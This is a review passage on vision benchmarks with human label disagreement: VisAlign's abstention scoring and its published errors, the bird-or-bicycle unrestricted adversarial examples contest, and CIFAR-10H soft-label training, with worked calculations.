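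A program that always abstains, without looking at the picture, does better. It scores 0 on the 300 Must-Act images and 400 on the 400 Must-Abstain images, plus one point for each Uncertain image that the cutoff reclassifies as Must-Abstain. Its total is between 400 and 600 at any value of *c*, so it always meets the minimum standard. It also does fairly well on the distance measure, with a distance of 1 in each of the three Must-Act categories, 0 in each of the four Must-Abstain categories and something in between for the Uncertain group. Its overall average is between 0.375 and 0.5.

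### Forty classifiers trained from scratch

The main experiment combined five network designs with eight ways of abstaining. ViT and Swin Transformer divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. DenseNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which scan the picture with small filters. MLP-Mixer also divides the picture into patches but combines them with simpler layers. Lee and colleagues gave each network about 300 million parameters and trained it five times from different random starting points. The training photographs showed only the ten mammals.

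The networks had ten outputs, one for each animal, so Lee and colleagues needed a separate way to calculate the probability of abstaining. They chose methods that work with any network and need neither a second model nor Must-Abstain examples in training. Some of these methods produce a raw distance rather than a probability, so they rescaled the results using a smaller set of images collected in the same way as the test set. They then shrank the ten animal probabilities so that these and the probability of abstaining added up to 1.

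The paper reports reliability scores but not the number of mistakes, which readers can calculate from the scores at any two values of *c*. A classifier that earns *R* points and makes *W* mistakes scores *R* − *cW*, so the difference between its scores at *c* = 0 and *c* = 450 is 450*W*. ViT with the softmax method, for example, scored 313 at *c* = 0 and −245,837 at *c* = 450, so it made (313 + 245,837)/450 = 547 mistakes in 900 images. Its score of −491,987 at *c* = 900 gives the same result.

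The next table shows the published distances for each method, averaged over the five network designs, and the number of mistakes calculated this way. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Reason for abstaining | Must-Act | Must-Abstain | Uncertain | Mistakes in 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | Probability is spread over many animals | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 488 |
| Adjusted softmax | The same, after rescaling the scores and slightly altering the picture | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 609 |
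| Mahalanobis detector | The picture's features are far from the centre of every class | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 532 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | The features are far from those of the closest training pictures | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 402 |
| TAPUDD | The features are far from every cluster of training pictures | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 577 |
| OpenMax | The features are far from the class's average | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 482 |
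| MC-Dropout | Probability stays spread out when parts of the network are switched off at random | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 609 |
| Deep Ensemble | Probability is spread out across five separately trained networks | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 435 |

These classifiers were much better at naming animals than at abstaining. On Must-Abstain images, the softmax method averaged 0.80, barely better than the 0.84 for spreading probability evenly over all eleven answers. Nearest neighbours did best on these images, but its score of 0.63 corresponds to a probability of only about 36 per cent on abstaining.

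Among the Must-Act categories, animals in unlikely places were harder than pictures with adversarial noise for every combination of network and method. DenseNet with the softmax method had a distance of 0.09 on ordinary photographs, 0.18 on noisy ones and 0.26 on animals in unlikely places. The pictures of animals in unlikely places are the only Must-Act images that came from an image generator, so the background, the generated style or both could explain their higher distances.

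Lee and colleagues report that the choice of abstention method mattered more than the choice of network. The average overall distance ranged from 0.56 to 0.69 across methods, but only from 0.59 to 0.65 across networks.

Adjusted softmax and MC-Dropout made the same number of mistakes because neither ever abstained. Both labelled every picture with the animal that each network scored highest. They may still have been able to tell trucks from tigers. A method can give every truck a higher abstention probability than every tiger and still never abstain, if the rescaling leaves all those probabilities below the threshold. Measuring selective risk at several levels of coverage would have distinguished a poor ranking of the pictures from a badly placed threshold.

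### What the text says about the results

The paper's discussion of the methods contradicts its results. It says that the three methods based on distance from the training data (Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and TAPUDD) suit Must-Act images, and that the two softmax methods suit Must-Abstain images. But the softmax methods did better on Must-Act images, with lower averages (0.30 and 0.27) than the distance-based methods (0.44 to 0.47). On Must-Abstain images, nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis clearly beat both softmax methods, and TAPUDD slightly beat the better of the two.

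In the discussion, Lee and colleagues seem to treat a larger distance as a better result. They explain the pattern by saying that a picture with one feature of a listed animal would lie close to that animal's class, so a distance-based method would answer when it should abstain. This is plausible for a hybrid, but it explains a result they didn't get. The final version repeats both the claim and the explanation from the preprint.

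It also says that distances for the Uncertain group were mostly between 0.5 and 0.6, but 29 of the 40 were above 0.6.

A separate table in the appendix gives the share of images on which each classifier was right, was wrong or abstained, which can be used to work out how the 200 Uncertain images divided at the cutoff. ViT with adjusted softmax never abstained, so all 253 of its points at *c* = 0 came from naming the right animal in images that counted as Must-Act. Its accuracy on those images was 63 per cent, so there must have been about 253/0.63 ≈ 400 of them. The results for the other four networks give nearly the same figure. About 100 of the Uncertain images therefore counted as Must-Act and about 100 as Must-Abstain.

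The same table also almost certainly has its column headings for wrong answers and abstentions swapped. For ViT with the softmax method, it lists 7 per cent wrong answers and 31 per cent abstentions on the 400 Must-Act images, and 84 per cent wrong answers on the 500 Must-Abstain images. That makes 28 + 420 = 448 mistakes, but the reliability scores imply 547. Swapping the 7 and the 31 gives 124 + 420 = 544, which matches apart from rounding. Other rows also fit only after the same swap. Lee and colleagues left the headings unchanged in the final version. Read as printed, the table would mean that adjusted softmax abstained on more than a third of ViT's Must-Act images and on none of the Must-Abstain images.

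With the Uncertain images divided this way, always abstaining scores about 500 points. All 40 classifiers score below zero at *c* = 450 and *c* = 900, so always abstaining beats them there. Even at *c* = 0, when mistakes carry no penalty, only Swin Transformer with nearest neighbours does better, scoring 526 with 257 mistakes. No classifier beats always abstaining on overall distance, where the lowest average is 0.522, for DenseNet with nearest neighbours, and always abstaining scores at most 0.5.

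Lee and colleagues conclude from the negative scores that current models aren't perfectly safe to deploy. That is true of the classifiers they trained, but comparing them with a program that declines every image shows more clearly how poor they were. The comparison also shows that the reliability score needs a second measure, such as coverage on Must-Act images, because a program that declines everything looks reliable on the score alone.

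### Starting from a network that has seen more pictures

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. They replaced each network's final layer, trained the new layer on the ten mammals and left the rest unchanged. The results improved sharply for some networks. These are the distances for ViT with the softmax method:

| Category | From scratch | Pretrained |
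|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary photographs | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 2. Unlikely places | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 3. Adversarial noise | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4. Other animals, objects and textures | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 5. Hybrids | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 6. Close relatives | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 7. Drawings, sculptures and other styles | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 8. Uncertain | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The network learned to decline trucks and guitars, but still named an animal in most hybrids and many drawings. The gold labels for those two categories are the most disputable, so the high distances don't show whether the network or the gold label differs from human judgment.

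Overlap between the pretraining and test data could also explain the gain on Category 4. ImageNet supplied the pretraining data and some of the photographs in Categories 1 and 4, so the networks may have trained on some of the test pictures. The pretraining data certainly included many of the same kinds of object. For example, the networks had already learned to recognise trucks, which are out-of-class for VisAlign.

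Results for the other networks are harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues suggest that transformers gained most because they capture features of the whole picture, while convolutional networks capture only local ones. But on ordinary photographs, the pretrained ConvNeXt had an average distance of 0.33 over its five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.39. DenseNet's average was 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.38. ViT's standard deviation was only 0.001. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of nearly 0.4 suggests that some runs learned the task and others failed almost completely. If so, the averages reflect how often training failed and are weak evidence of what a convolutional network can perceive.

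ViT had a worse overall distance with nearest neighbours (0.460) than with the softmax method (0.322). This again contradicts the statement in the discussion that transformers with nearest neighbours had the best distances.

The researchers also tried two methods of pretraining without labels, SimCLR and BYOL. Their effect depended on the network. With SimCLR and the softmax method, DenseNet got worse at ordinary photographs (from 0.09 to 0.30) and better at declining out-of-class pictures (from 0.81 to 0.60), and its overall average barely changed. The Swin Transformer results need checking before use. For the softmax method, the SimCLR and BYOL figures are identical to three decimal places in all eight categories, as are their standard deviations and reliability scores. Two different training methods would hardly ever produce such identical results, so one set of figures is probably a copy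 of the other. The comparison figures for MC-Dropout and OpenMax are also swapped.

### Is closeness to people a proxy for reliability?

In the main experiment, classifiers with shorter distances had higher reliability scores. Lee and colleagues say in the preprint that this correlation proves that alignment with people can serve as a proxy for reliability. The final version moves the analysis to an appendix but keeps the wording. The pattern is clear in the published figures for the 40 classifiers, which give a correlation of about 0.87 between overall distance and number of mistakes.

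The correlation is unsurprising because both scores come from the same eleven probabilities on the same 900 images. For 700 of them, the distance depends only on the probability of the gold response, and the reliability score depends on whether the classifier chose that response. Raising that probability shortens the distance and usually improves the choice. The correlation shows that two ways of scoring the same outputs tend to agree. Testing whether distance can stand in for reliability would require measuring reliability in another setting, for instance by counting the serious mistakes that the same classifiers make on photographs from a working wildlife camera.

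The pretrained classifiers show that the two scores can also conflict. The table below adds some of these classifiers to the earlier results, with the always-abstaining program for comparison.

| Classifier | Overall distance | Points at *c* = 0 | Mistakes in 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, softmax, from scratch | 0.629 | 313 | 547 |
| Swin Transformer, nearest neighbours, from scratch | 0.523 | 526 | 257 |
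| ViT, Deep Ensemble, pretrained | 0.321 | 708 | 175 |
| ViT, nearest neighbours, pretrained | 0.460 | 639 | 66 |
| DenseNet, nearest neighbours, pretrained | 0.654 | 489 | 107 |
| Always abstain | 0.375 to 0.5 | about 500 | 0 |

ViT with Deep Ensemble has the shortest distance in the paper but makes more than twice as many mistakes as ViT with nearest neighbours. DenseNet with nearest neighbours has a longer distance than the from-scratch ViT in the first row but makes a fifth as many mistakes. The reliability score reverses the distance ranking when it penalises mistakes heavily.

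The cause, as in the tiger example, is that distance does not distinguish abstention from a wrong answer. When a clear picture of a tiger calls for an answer, moving probability from "tiger" to abstention increases the distance exactly as much as moving it to "zebra". In the reliability score, abstaining earns one point less than a correct answer, and naming a zebra lowers the score by a further *c*. Nearest neighbours gave a good deal of probability to abstention even on ordinary photographs, where its distance with the pretrained ViT was 0.40, compared with 0.06 for Deep Ensemble. That caution increases its distance but protects it from penalties in the reliability score. Distance is therefore a reasonable guide to reliability among classifiers that rarely abstain, as most in the main experiment do, but a poor one for comparing them with more cautious classifiers.

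Even the pretrained classifiers are worth using only if the penalty *c* for naming the wrong animal is fairly small. ViT with nearest neighbours scores 639 − 66*c*, which falls below the 500 points for always abstaining once *c* exceeds about 2.1. The pretrained Swin Transformer with nearest neighbours stays above 500 the longest. It scores 732 − 76*c*, which drops below 500 just above *c* = 3. If the penalty is four points or more, always abstaining beats every classifier in both experiments. Scores for penalties between 1 and 10 would have been far more useful to a user than scores for 450 and 900.

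### Later results

These figures are best read as historical, because they all describe networks from 2023 or earlier and there appear to be no published tests of 2025 or 2026 models on the dataset. In August 2026, Lee and colleagues' collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, still listed only the original paper and the test images. Their leaderboard requires eleven probabilities for each image, which an ordinary classifier with an abstention method can supply directly. A system that answers questions about pictures in words would first have to convert its replies into probabilities, and its distance would depend partly on how it did so.

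Searches for newer results can also turn up a different VisAlign. *Towards Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Refining Textual Embeddings* (2025) uses the name for a training method that makes vision-language models less likely to describe objects that aren't in the picture. Its evaluations use other benchmarks, including POPE, and are unrelated to the 900 images and their three groups.

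## The bird-or-bicycle contest: counting only images that all judges agree on

VisAlign keeps the pictures that people disagree about and records how the raters split. Five years earlier, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), a paper by researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI, proposed a contest that discards such pictures. A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" for any picture, and attackers try to fool it with any pictures they like. The model loses if it answers "bicycle" for even one picture that plainly shows a bird, or "bird" for one that plainly shows a bicycle.

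Attackers would have the model's code and trained weights, which they could use to search for its weak points. The first model to survive 90 days of attacks would win half the prize pool, and successful attackers would share the other half.

Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably tell them apart and existing models could already do so perfectly on ordinary photographs. Any failure would therefore come from the attack, not the difficulty of the task.

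### How a picture becomes unambiguous

The contest's question is whether a picture is unambiguously a bird, unambiguously a bicycle, or "ambiguous / not obvious". The designers took photographs from OpenImages, a public collection, showed each to several human judges and kept only those that every judge found obvious. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) gives the dataset's size as 30,000 images.

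Judges first decide whether a bird, or a depiction of one, appears anywhere in the picture, and then do the same for bicycles. They can answer "definitely yes", "definitely no" or one of two unsure options. A judge should choose a "definitely" answer only if confident that no other judge would guess the opposite. Someone who is sure of a bird but expects others to doubt it should choose an unsure answer.

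A judge who rules out one class and thinks the other may be present then marks the pixels of the largest bird or bicycle and answers some questions about it. The picture passes only if, for every judge:

- one class is definitely present and the other definitely absent
- the largest object takes up at least half of the picture
- the object lies wholly inside the frame, with nothing in front of it
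- the object is real, or a photorealistic rendering, and not a toy, painting or sculpture.

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) gives a bird riding a bicycle as an example of an ambiguous picture, and an aerial view of a park and random noise as examples of pictures that are not obvious. The contest would also exclude a sharp photograph of a bicycle with a toy bird on the handlebars, because the toy counts as a depiction of a bird. It would exclude a careful drawing of a bird too, whereas VisAlign would keep the drawing and require a model to decline it.

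The size condition is hard to apply to bicycles because most of the area inside their outline is empty. If judges marked only the tubes, tyres and spokes, hardly any photographs would qualify. They presumably marked everything inside the outline, but Brown and colleagues don't specify this.

### When the judges split

If even one judge is unsure about a picture, it is left out of the dataset or, if an attacker submitted it, doesn't count, whatever the model answered. At least three judges would look at each attack. A defender who thought an accepted picture was ambiguous could appeal to a review board, which would consult more judges or decide for itself. Attackers could appeal in exceptional cases, but Brown and colleagues expected them to find it easier to upload a similar picture instead.

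| Picture | Model names the right class | Model abstains | Model names the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's picture, judges unanimous | Model survives | Model survives | Model is out |
| Attacker's picture, judges not unanimous | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The contest therefore has no must-abstain group, even though its question has three answers. It doesn't penalize a model that labels random noise "bicycle" with complete confidence. The attackers' pictures aren't a must-classify group either, because abstaining on them is as safe as classifying them correctly.

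The contest does not use label distributions for the rejected pictures, but the organisers planned to publish every judge's responses, so other researchers could have worked them out.

### Why the contest needed judges

Most earlier research on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) used slightly altered copies of labelled photographs, like those in VisAlign's Category 3. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that researchers limit the changes mainly to save labour. They would like to test classifiers on arbitrary pictures, but asking people to label every attack is slow and expensive. If the changes are small enough, the original photograph's label still applies to the copy.

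Real attackers have no reason to respect that limit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of people who illegally stream a boxing match and crop or re-film it to evade automatic detection. The changes are obvious, but the viewers don't mind. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the limit and generated pictures from scratch. The bird-or-bicycle contest would also have accepted new photographs, 3D renderings and composites. Such pictures may have no labelled original, so people have to label them.

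To show how little the older tests cover, Brown and colleagues estimate that at most one possible image in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴ lies within the usual limit of some ImageNet test picture, but their formula, 40,152 × (32/256)^(229²), gives about one in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴. Both figures make the argument look stronger than it is, because nearly all possible images are random noise, which the contest would reject anyway.

Requiring all judges to agree, rather than a majority, protects defenders from bad labels, since a single wrong label could eliminate a sound model. Suppose each judge independently passes a faulty picture one time in twenty. At least two of three judges would pass it with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, and all three would pass it with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125. A team could submit up to ten attacks a day, or 900 in 90 days. If all 900 were faulty, a majority rule would let through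 about six or seven, while a unanimity rule would probably let through none.

The protection is weaker for borderline pictures. If half of all judges would accept a picture, three judges all accept it one time in eight. An attacker who uploads ten such pictures in a day gets at least one through with probability 1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.74. With ten judges per picture, that probability is about 0.01. Three judges are too few against someone who can keep trying, so the contest would have relied heavily on appeals.

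### What unanimity leaves behind

Adding judges also removes good pictures. If each judge independently accepts a good picture with probability 0.95, five judges all accept it with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, and ten with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Five judges would therefore discard about 23 good pictures in 100, and ten would discard about 40.

Some pictures are plainer than others and have higher acceptance rates. For example, 1,000 candidates could include 500 very plain pictures with an acceptance rate of 0.99 and 500 slightly harder ones with a rate of 0.91, and the average would still be 0.95. If every picture had the same acceptance rate, these losses would be random and the surviving pictures would be no plainer than the discarded ones.

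| Judges | Very plain pictures kept | Harder pictures kept | Share of kept pictures that are very plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 3 | 485 | 377 | 56% |
| 5 | 475 | 312 | 60% |
| 10 | 452 | 195 | 70% |

The number of judges therefore affects how hard the test is. Two datasets of pictures that all judges agreed on aren't comparable if one used three judges and the other ten.

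Pictures that people agree on also tend to be easier for models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built three new test sets for ImageNet from the same pool of photographs. They asked online workers to pick out the pictures that showed a given class, and recorded the share of workers who picked each one. That share averaged 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93 in the three sets. The models' average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first set than on the original test set, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. The researchers checked the labels in all three sets by hand, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the difference.

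High accuracy on clean bird-or-bicycle pictures is therefore unimpressive. High accuracy under attack would be more impressive, because the attacker looks for pictures that are easy for people but hard for the model. The judges confirm only that the pictures are easy for people.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier definitions of unrestricted adversarial examples, including the contest's, as informal, and uses a looser rule for agreement. An altered picture must keep the original's most common human label, so six votes out of ten for "bird" would be enough. The definition still excludes originals with more than one valid label, because an attacker could otherwise claim success when the model had given another correct answer. It also requires that people find the altered picture about as natural as the original, whereas the contest would accept an obvious photomontage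 if it clearly showed a bird.

### Why a model can't win by always abstaining

A model that always abstains never makes a mistake, so without another rule it would win the contest. (On VisAlign, always abstaining earns about 500 of 900 points.) Brown and colleagues prevent this by requiring every model to pass a test on a private set of clean pictures before it can enter.

The contest's requirement on clean images appears in three forms that aren't equivalent: 80 per cent accuracy on the clean set, abstention on no more than 20 per cent of it, and perfect accuracy on 80 per cent of it. A model that answers all of 100 clean pictures and gets 85 right satisfies the first two. To satisfy the third, it probably has to get all of its 80 most confident answers right. The warm-up's leaderboard gives accuracy at 80 per cent coverage, which suggests that the third version is the intended one. In the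 terms defined earlier, that version requires a selective risk of 0 at a coverage of 0.8.

The requirement is lenient because a model may decline a fifth of these pictures, even though every judge found all of them obvious. It also applies only to ordinary photographs. Brown and colleagues explicitly allow a model to abstain on every attack, so a defender could win with a model that answers typical photographs and declines anything unusual, such as a bicycle seen from directly above. The organisers kept the test set private and reserved the right to run further checks, which would help to catch a model that had merely learned to recognise the test pictures, but a very cautious model would still be within the rules.

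### What a broken or unbroken model would prove

A successful attack is unusually strong evidence against a model, because anyone can look at the picture, see a bird and check that the model answered "bicycle", without trusting an average or a statistical assumption. Surviving the contest is weaker evidence that a model is reliable, because it shows only that nobody found such a picture in 90 days. It is still stronger evidence than a good score on a fixed test, since the attackers can study the model and have money to gain.

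Neither result would show how a model handles pictures that people disagree about. Brown and colleagues motivate the contest with a self-driving car whose vision system is confident that the road is clear when someone is standing in it. The person might be far away, badly lit or half hidden by a parked van. The contest excludes birds and bicycles that are similarly hard to see, because its rules require the object to be large, complete and unobstructed. A model could win the main prize and still confidently call a blurred bird a bicycle, if one judge had hesitated over the image.

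### The warm-up, and whether the contest ever ran

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed methods of attack. The spatial attack tries many small rotations and shifts of a picture. SPSA makes small pixel changes and uses the model's outputs to estimate which ones increase its error. The boundary attack needs only the model's final decisions, and searches along the line where the answer switches from one class to the other. The project's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists these results for the bird-or-bicycle task, all as accuracy at 80 per cent coverage:

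| Model | Date | Clean | Common corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zhang and Li | January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95% |
| Google Brain baseline, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4% |
| Google Brain baseline, trained on extra bird-or-bicycle pictures | October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8% |

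The baselines, which had no special defence, were nearly perfect on clean pictures but wrong on almost every picture from the two pixel attacks, even though they could decline a fifth of them.

The perfect scores in the top row don't show that the problem was solved, because Brown and colleagues had themselves built a trivial defence that stopped both pixel attacks. It added random noise to each picture, which kept shifting the line that the boundary attack tries to follow, and rounded the model's outputs to 0 or 1, which left SPSA with no gradual changes to measure. Qin and Uesato's model may have been far better than this defence, but the warm-up couldn't show that. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe robustness to small pixel changes as largely unsolved.

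The full contest almost certainly never ran. The GitHub page has a notice that the organisers are verifying Qin and Uesato's claim and "preparing to launch the full-fledged version of the contest". A copy held by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates that notice to April 2020. The project's files last changed on 17 September 2020, and a listing of *unrestricted adversarial examples* updated in December 2025 still gives that date for the last change. None of these pages mentions a launch, a staked model or a prize.

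The unanimity rule shaped the dataset, but the organisers seem never to have applied it to images from the attackers it was meant for. Every warm-up attack altered a picture that already had a label, so the organisers could use the older method of keeping that label, without asking a judge.

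## CIFAR-10H: human disagreement recorded as the label

The bird-or-bicycle contest drops a picture if one judge hesitates. A year later, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, kept every picture and used the disagreement as the label. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. These are colour pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 1,000 for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. For each image, CIFAR-10H gives the share of about fifty people who chose each class.

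CIFAR-10H doesn't sort its images into groups. The same formula scores a picture that everyone calls a truck and one that raters disagree about, and only the label distribution distinguishes them. The dataset has no images that must be declined, and neither the raters nor the models can decline one.

### Half a million answers

Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are small. People seldom misname sharp pictures of distinct classes, so fifty answers to each would vary little. Some of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H therefore comes from unclear images, and some from pairs of animals or pairs of vehicles that look alike.

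The raters were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. After some practice, each saw 200 images, 20 from each class, and clicked one of ten labels around the picture. They were asked to be fast and accurate but had no time limit. Label positions varied from person to person, so a habit of clicking one spot wouldn't favour one class. An obvious picture appeared every 20 images as an attention check, and the researchers removed the 14 people (of 2,571) who got fewer than 75 per cent of these right. The other 2,557 gave 511,400 answers, between 47 and 63 for each image. At $1.50 a person, the survey cost less than $4,000 before platform fees.

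The attention checks catch people who click without looking, but not careful people who recognise the obvious pictures and guess at the unclear ones.

About 30 per cent of the images account for most of the disagreement. *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on average, 95 per cent of the answers to an image match the majority's. It also reports that, among the pictures CIFAR-10 labels "cat", the share of raters who agreed with the label ranges from 4 to 100 per cent. For a few of these pictures, most raters saw a dog, a frog or a deer.

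### Scoring a model against a distribution

Peterson and colleagues score a model by cross-entropy. If a share *p* of the raters chose a class and the model gives that class probability *q*, the loss for the image is

−Σ *p* ln *q*,

added up over the ten classes. The term −ln *q* is a penalty that is 0 when *q* is 1, about 0.7 when *q* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *q* is 0.01. The loss is the average penalty, weighted by how many raters chose each class.

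Suppose 60 per cent of raters call an image a cat and 40 per cent a dog, and its original label is "cat". A model that predicts exactly those probabilities has a loss of 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673. The table compares this model with four others.

| Model's probabilities | Top answer | Loss against "cat" alone | Loss against the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 0.60, dog 0.40 | cat | 0.51 | 0.67 |
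| Cat 0.98, dog 0.01, truck 0.01 | cat | 0.02 | 1.85 |
| Cat 0.60, dog 0.01, truck 0.39 | cat | 0.51 | 2.15 |
| Cat 0.40, dog 0.60 | dog | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 for every class | none | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish the first three models. The very confident model has the lowest loss when "cat" is the only correct answer, but when scored against the raters' labels, it has a higher loss than a model whose top answer is "dog". The last row is the closest a model can come to abstaining, and its loss is 2.30 on every image, however unclear the image is.

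Even a model whose predictions perfectly match the distribution of human labels has a loss above zero whenever people disagree. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) gives the average loss for a perfect match on CIFAR-10H as 0.147, so a model with a loss of 0.30 is about 0.15 above the best possible result.

### What training on the distributions changed

In their first experiment, Peterson and colleagues trained eight convolutional networks on CIFAR-10H images, once with the original labels and once with the distributions of human labels. On new CIFAR-10 images, training with the distributions raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent and reduced the loss against the original labels from 0.7 to 0.5. On the ImageNet-Far set, whose pictures were least like the training data, accuracy rose from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent and the loss fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Networks trained with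 the distributions made nearly as many mistakes as those trained with the original labels, but with much less confidence.

ImageNet-Far tests whether a network can extend its classes to similar things, so the correct answer for a zebra is "horse" and for a gazelle "deer". VisAlign puts close relatives of its classes in the must-abstain group, so it counts this kind of generalisation as an error.

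A second experiment started with networks already trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and trained them further with different kinds of label. These are losses averaged over the eight networks, calculated from Peterson and colleagues' published figures. CIFAR-10.1 is a later set of similar pictures, with one label each.

| Labels used in further training | Against the raters | Against the original labels | On CIFAR-10.1 |
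|---|---|---|---|
| Original single labels | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Blended pairs of images and their labels (mixup) | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| The average distribution for each class | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Each image's own distribution | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Training on each image's own distribution produced the closest match to the raters by a clear margin. On new pictures, though, it was barely better than training on class averages, which give every cat the same ten numbers. Most of the benefit there seems to come from learning which classes generally look alike, such as cats and dogs, so a developer who only wants better results on new pictures could probably collect far fewer answers from raters.

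The paper's abstract also claims robustness to adversarial attacks, which is an overstatement. Under the fast gradient sign method, average accuracy rose from 21 to 25 per cent, with gains for five of the eight networks, and average loss fell from 5.7 to 2.8. Under a stronger attack that takes many such steps, accuracy was 1 per cent instead of 0. As with the new pictures, the main change was lower confidence in wrong answers.

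Some of the gain in accuracy may come from corrected labels. If CIFAR-10 labels a picture a cat and nearly every rater calls it a frog, the distribution corrects the label as well as recording doubt. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects on handwritten digits by adding a third kind of label, the new raters' majority answer. On digits that people disagreed about, LeNet, a small network, reached 72.5 per cent accuracy with the original labels, 69.8 with the majority labels and 74.7 with the distributions, all measured against the original labels. Results varied by about two points between training runs, so the advantage over the original labels is uncertain. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that distributions improve accuracy but help more by making confidence realistic on hard images.

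Later work supports that main benefit. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports that, on three datasets of images and text, training on distributions at least matched the accuracy of single-label training and reduced divergence from the raters by 32 per cent on average.

### Raters who see nothing still have to choose

CIFAR-10H gave raters no "can't tell" option, so they had to guess when they couldn't recognise an image. The data therefore mix these guesses with confusion between classes.

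In a hypothetical example, 50 people see each of two pictures. The first clearly shows a small furry animal that could be a cat or a dog. The second is a dark blur in which 10 people make out a cat and 40 see nothing. Those 40 must still choose a label, and half pick "cat" and half pick "dog" because these are the most familiar animals on the list.

| | Clear but ambiguous animal | Dark blur |
|---|---|---|
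| Raters who see a cat | 30 | 10 |
| Raters who see a dog | 20 | 0 |
| Raters who see nothing | 0 | 40 |
| Recorded without an abstention option | cat 0.6, dog 0.4 | cat 0.6, dog 0.4 |
| Recorded with one | cat 0.6, dog 0.4 | cat 0.2, abstain 0.8 |

The same output minimizes cross-entropy for both pictures, although a classifier should respond to them differently. A brighter photograph might make the correct label clear for the second picture but not for the first. If the 40 people had guessed evenly among all ten classes, each class would have received four of their votes, and a few votes for "ship" and "truck" might have alerted a researcher. But people may not guess evenly.

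Guessing can also hide uncertainty completely. In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026), raters often gave faint or noisy galaxies unanimous labels even though they were unsure. The same would happen in CIFAR-10H if raters all guessed "cat" for every blurry brown image. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, distributes a version of CIFAR-10H that includes each rater's answers and an identifier. A researcher could use these to look for raters with unusual habits, but not to find out who would have abstained.

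An abstention option like VisAlign's eleventh answer would separate the two pictures. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, propose a measure for surveys with such an option. Let *a* be the share of raters who say they can't solve the task, and *d* the probability that two people who do answer will disagree. The ambiguity is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*d*.

For the clear animal, *a* is 0 and *d* is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48, so the ambiguity is 0.48. For the blur, *a* is 0.8 and *d* is 0, so the ambiguity is 0.8. Without the option, both pictures would score 0.48. The same combined score can still have different causes, because a picture that 48 per cent of raters decline and the rest call a cat also scores 0.48. To distinguish the two kinds of disagreement, a benchmark should report *a* and *d* separately.

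Pavlovic and colleagues used a more detailed questionnaire, in which raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. A rater who hesitated between a 4 and a 9 could mark only those two "unsure", and one who saw only a smear could mark all ten "unsure". Answering "no" to all ten put the image in a non-digit class.

Annotators may decline to label a picture even when it is clear. In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), two experienced annotators reviewed ImageNet pictures that others had left without a label. They blamed low resolution for only 10 per cent. Another 38 per cent were clear pictures whose possible classes looked too similar for a non-specialist to tell apart.

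### From CIFAR-10 to pig tails and plankton

High agreement on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to more specialised pictures. Schmarje and colleagues assembled ten image sets with several answers per image, including CIFAR-10H and a set of computer-generated circles and ellipses. Six of them show the range:

| Image set | Images | Classes | Answers per image | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
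| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 | 10 | 51 | 95% |
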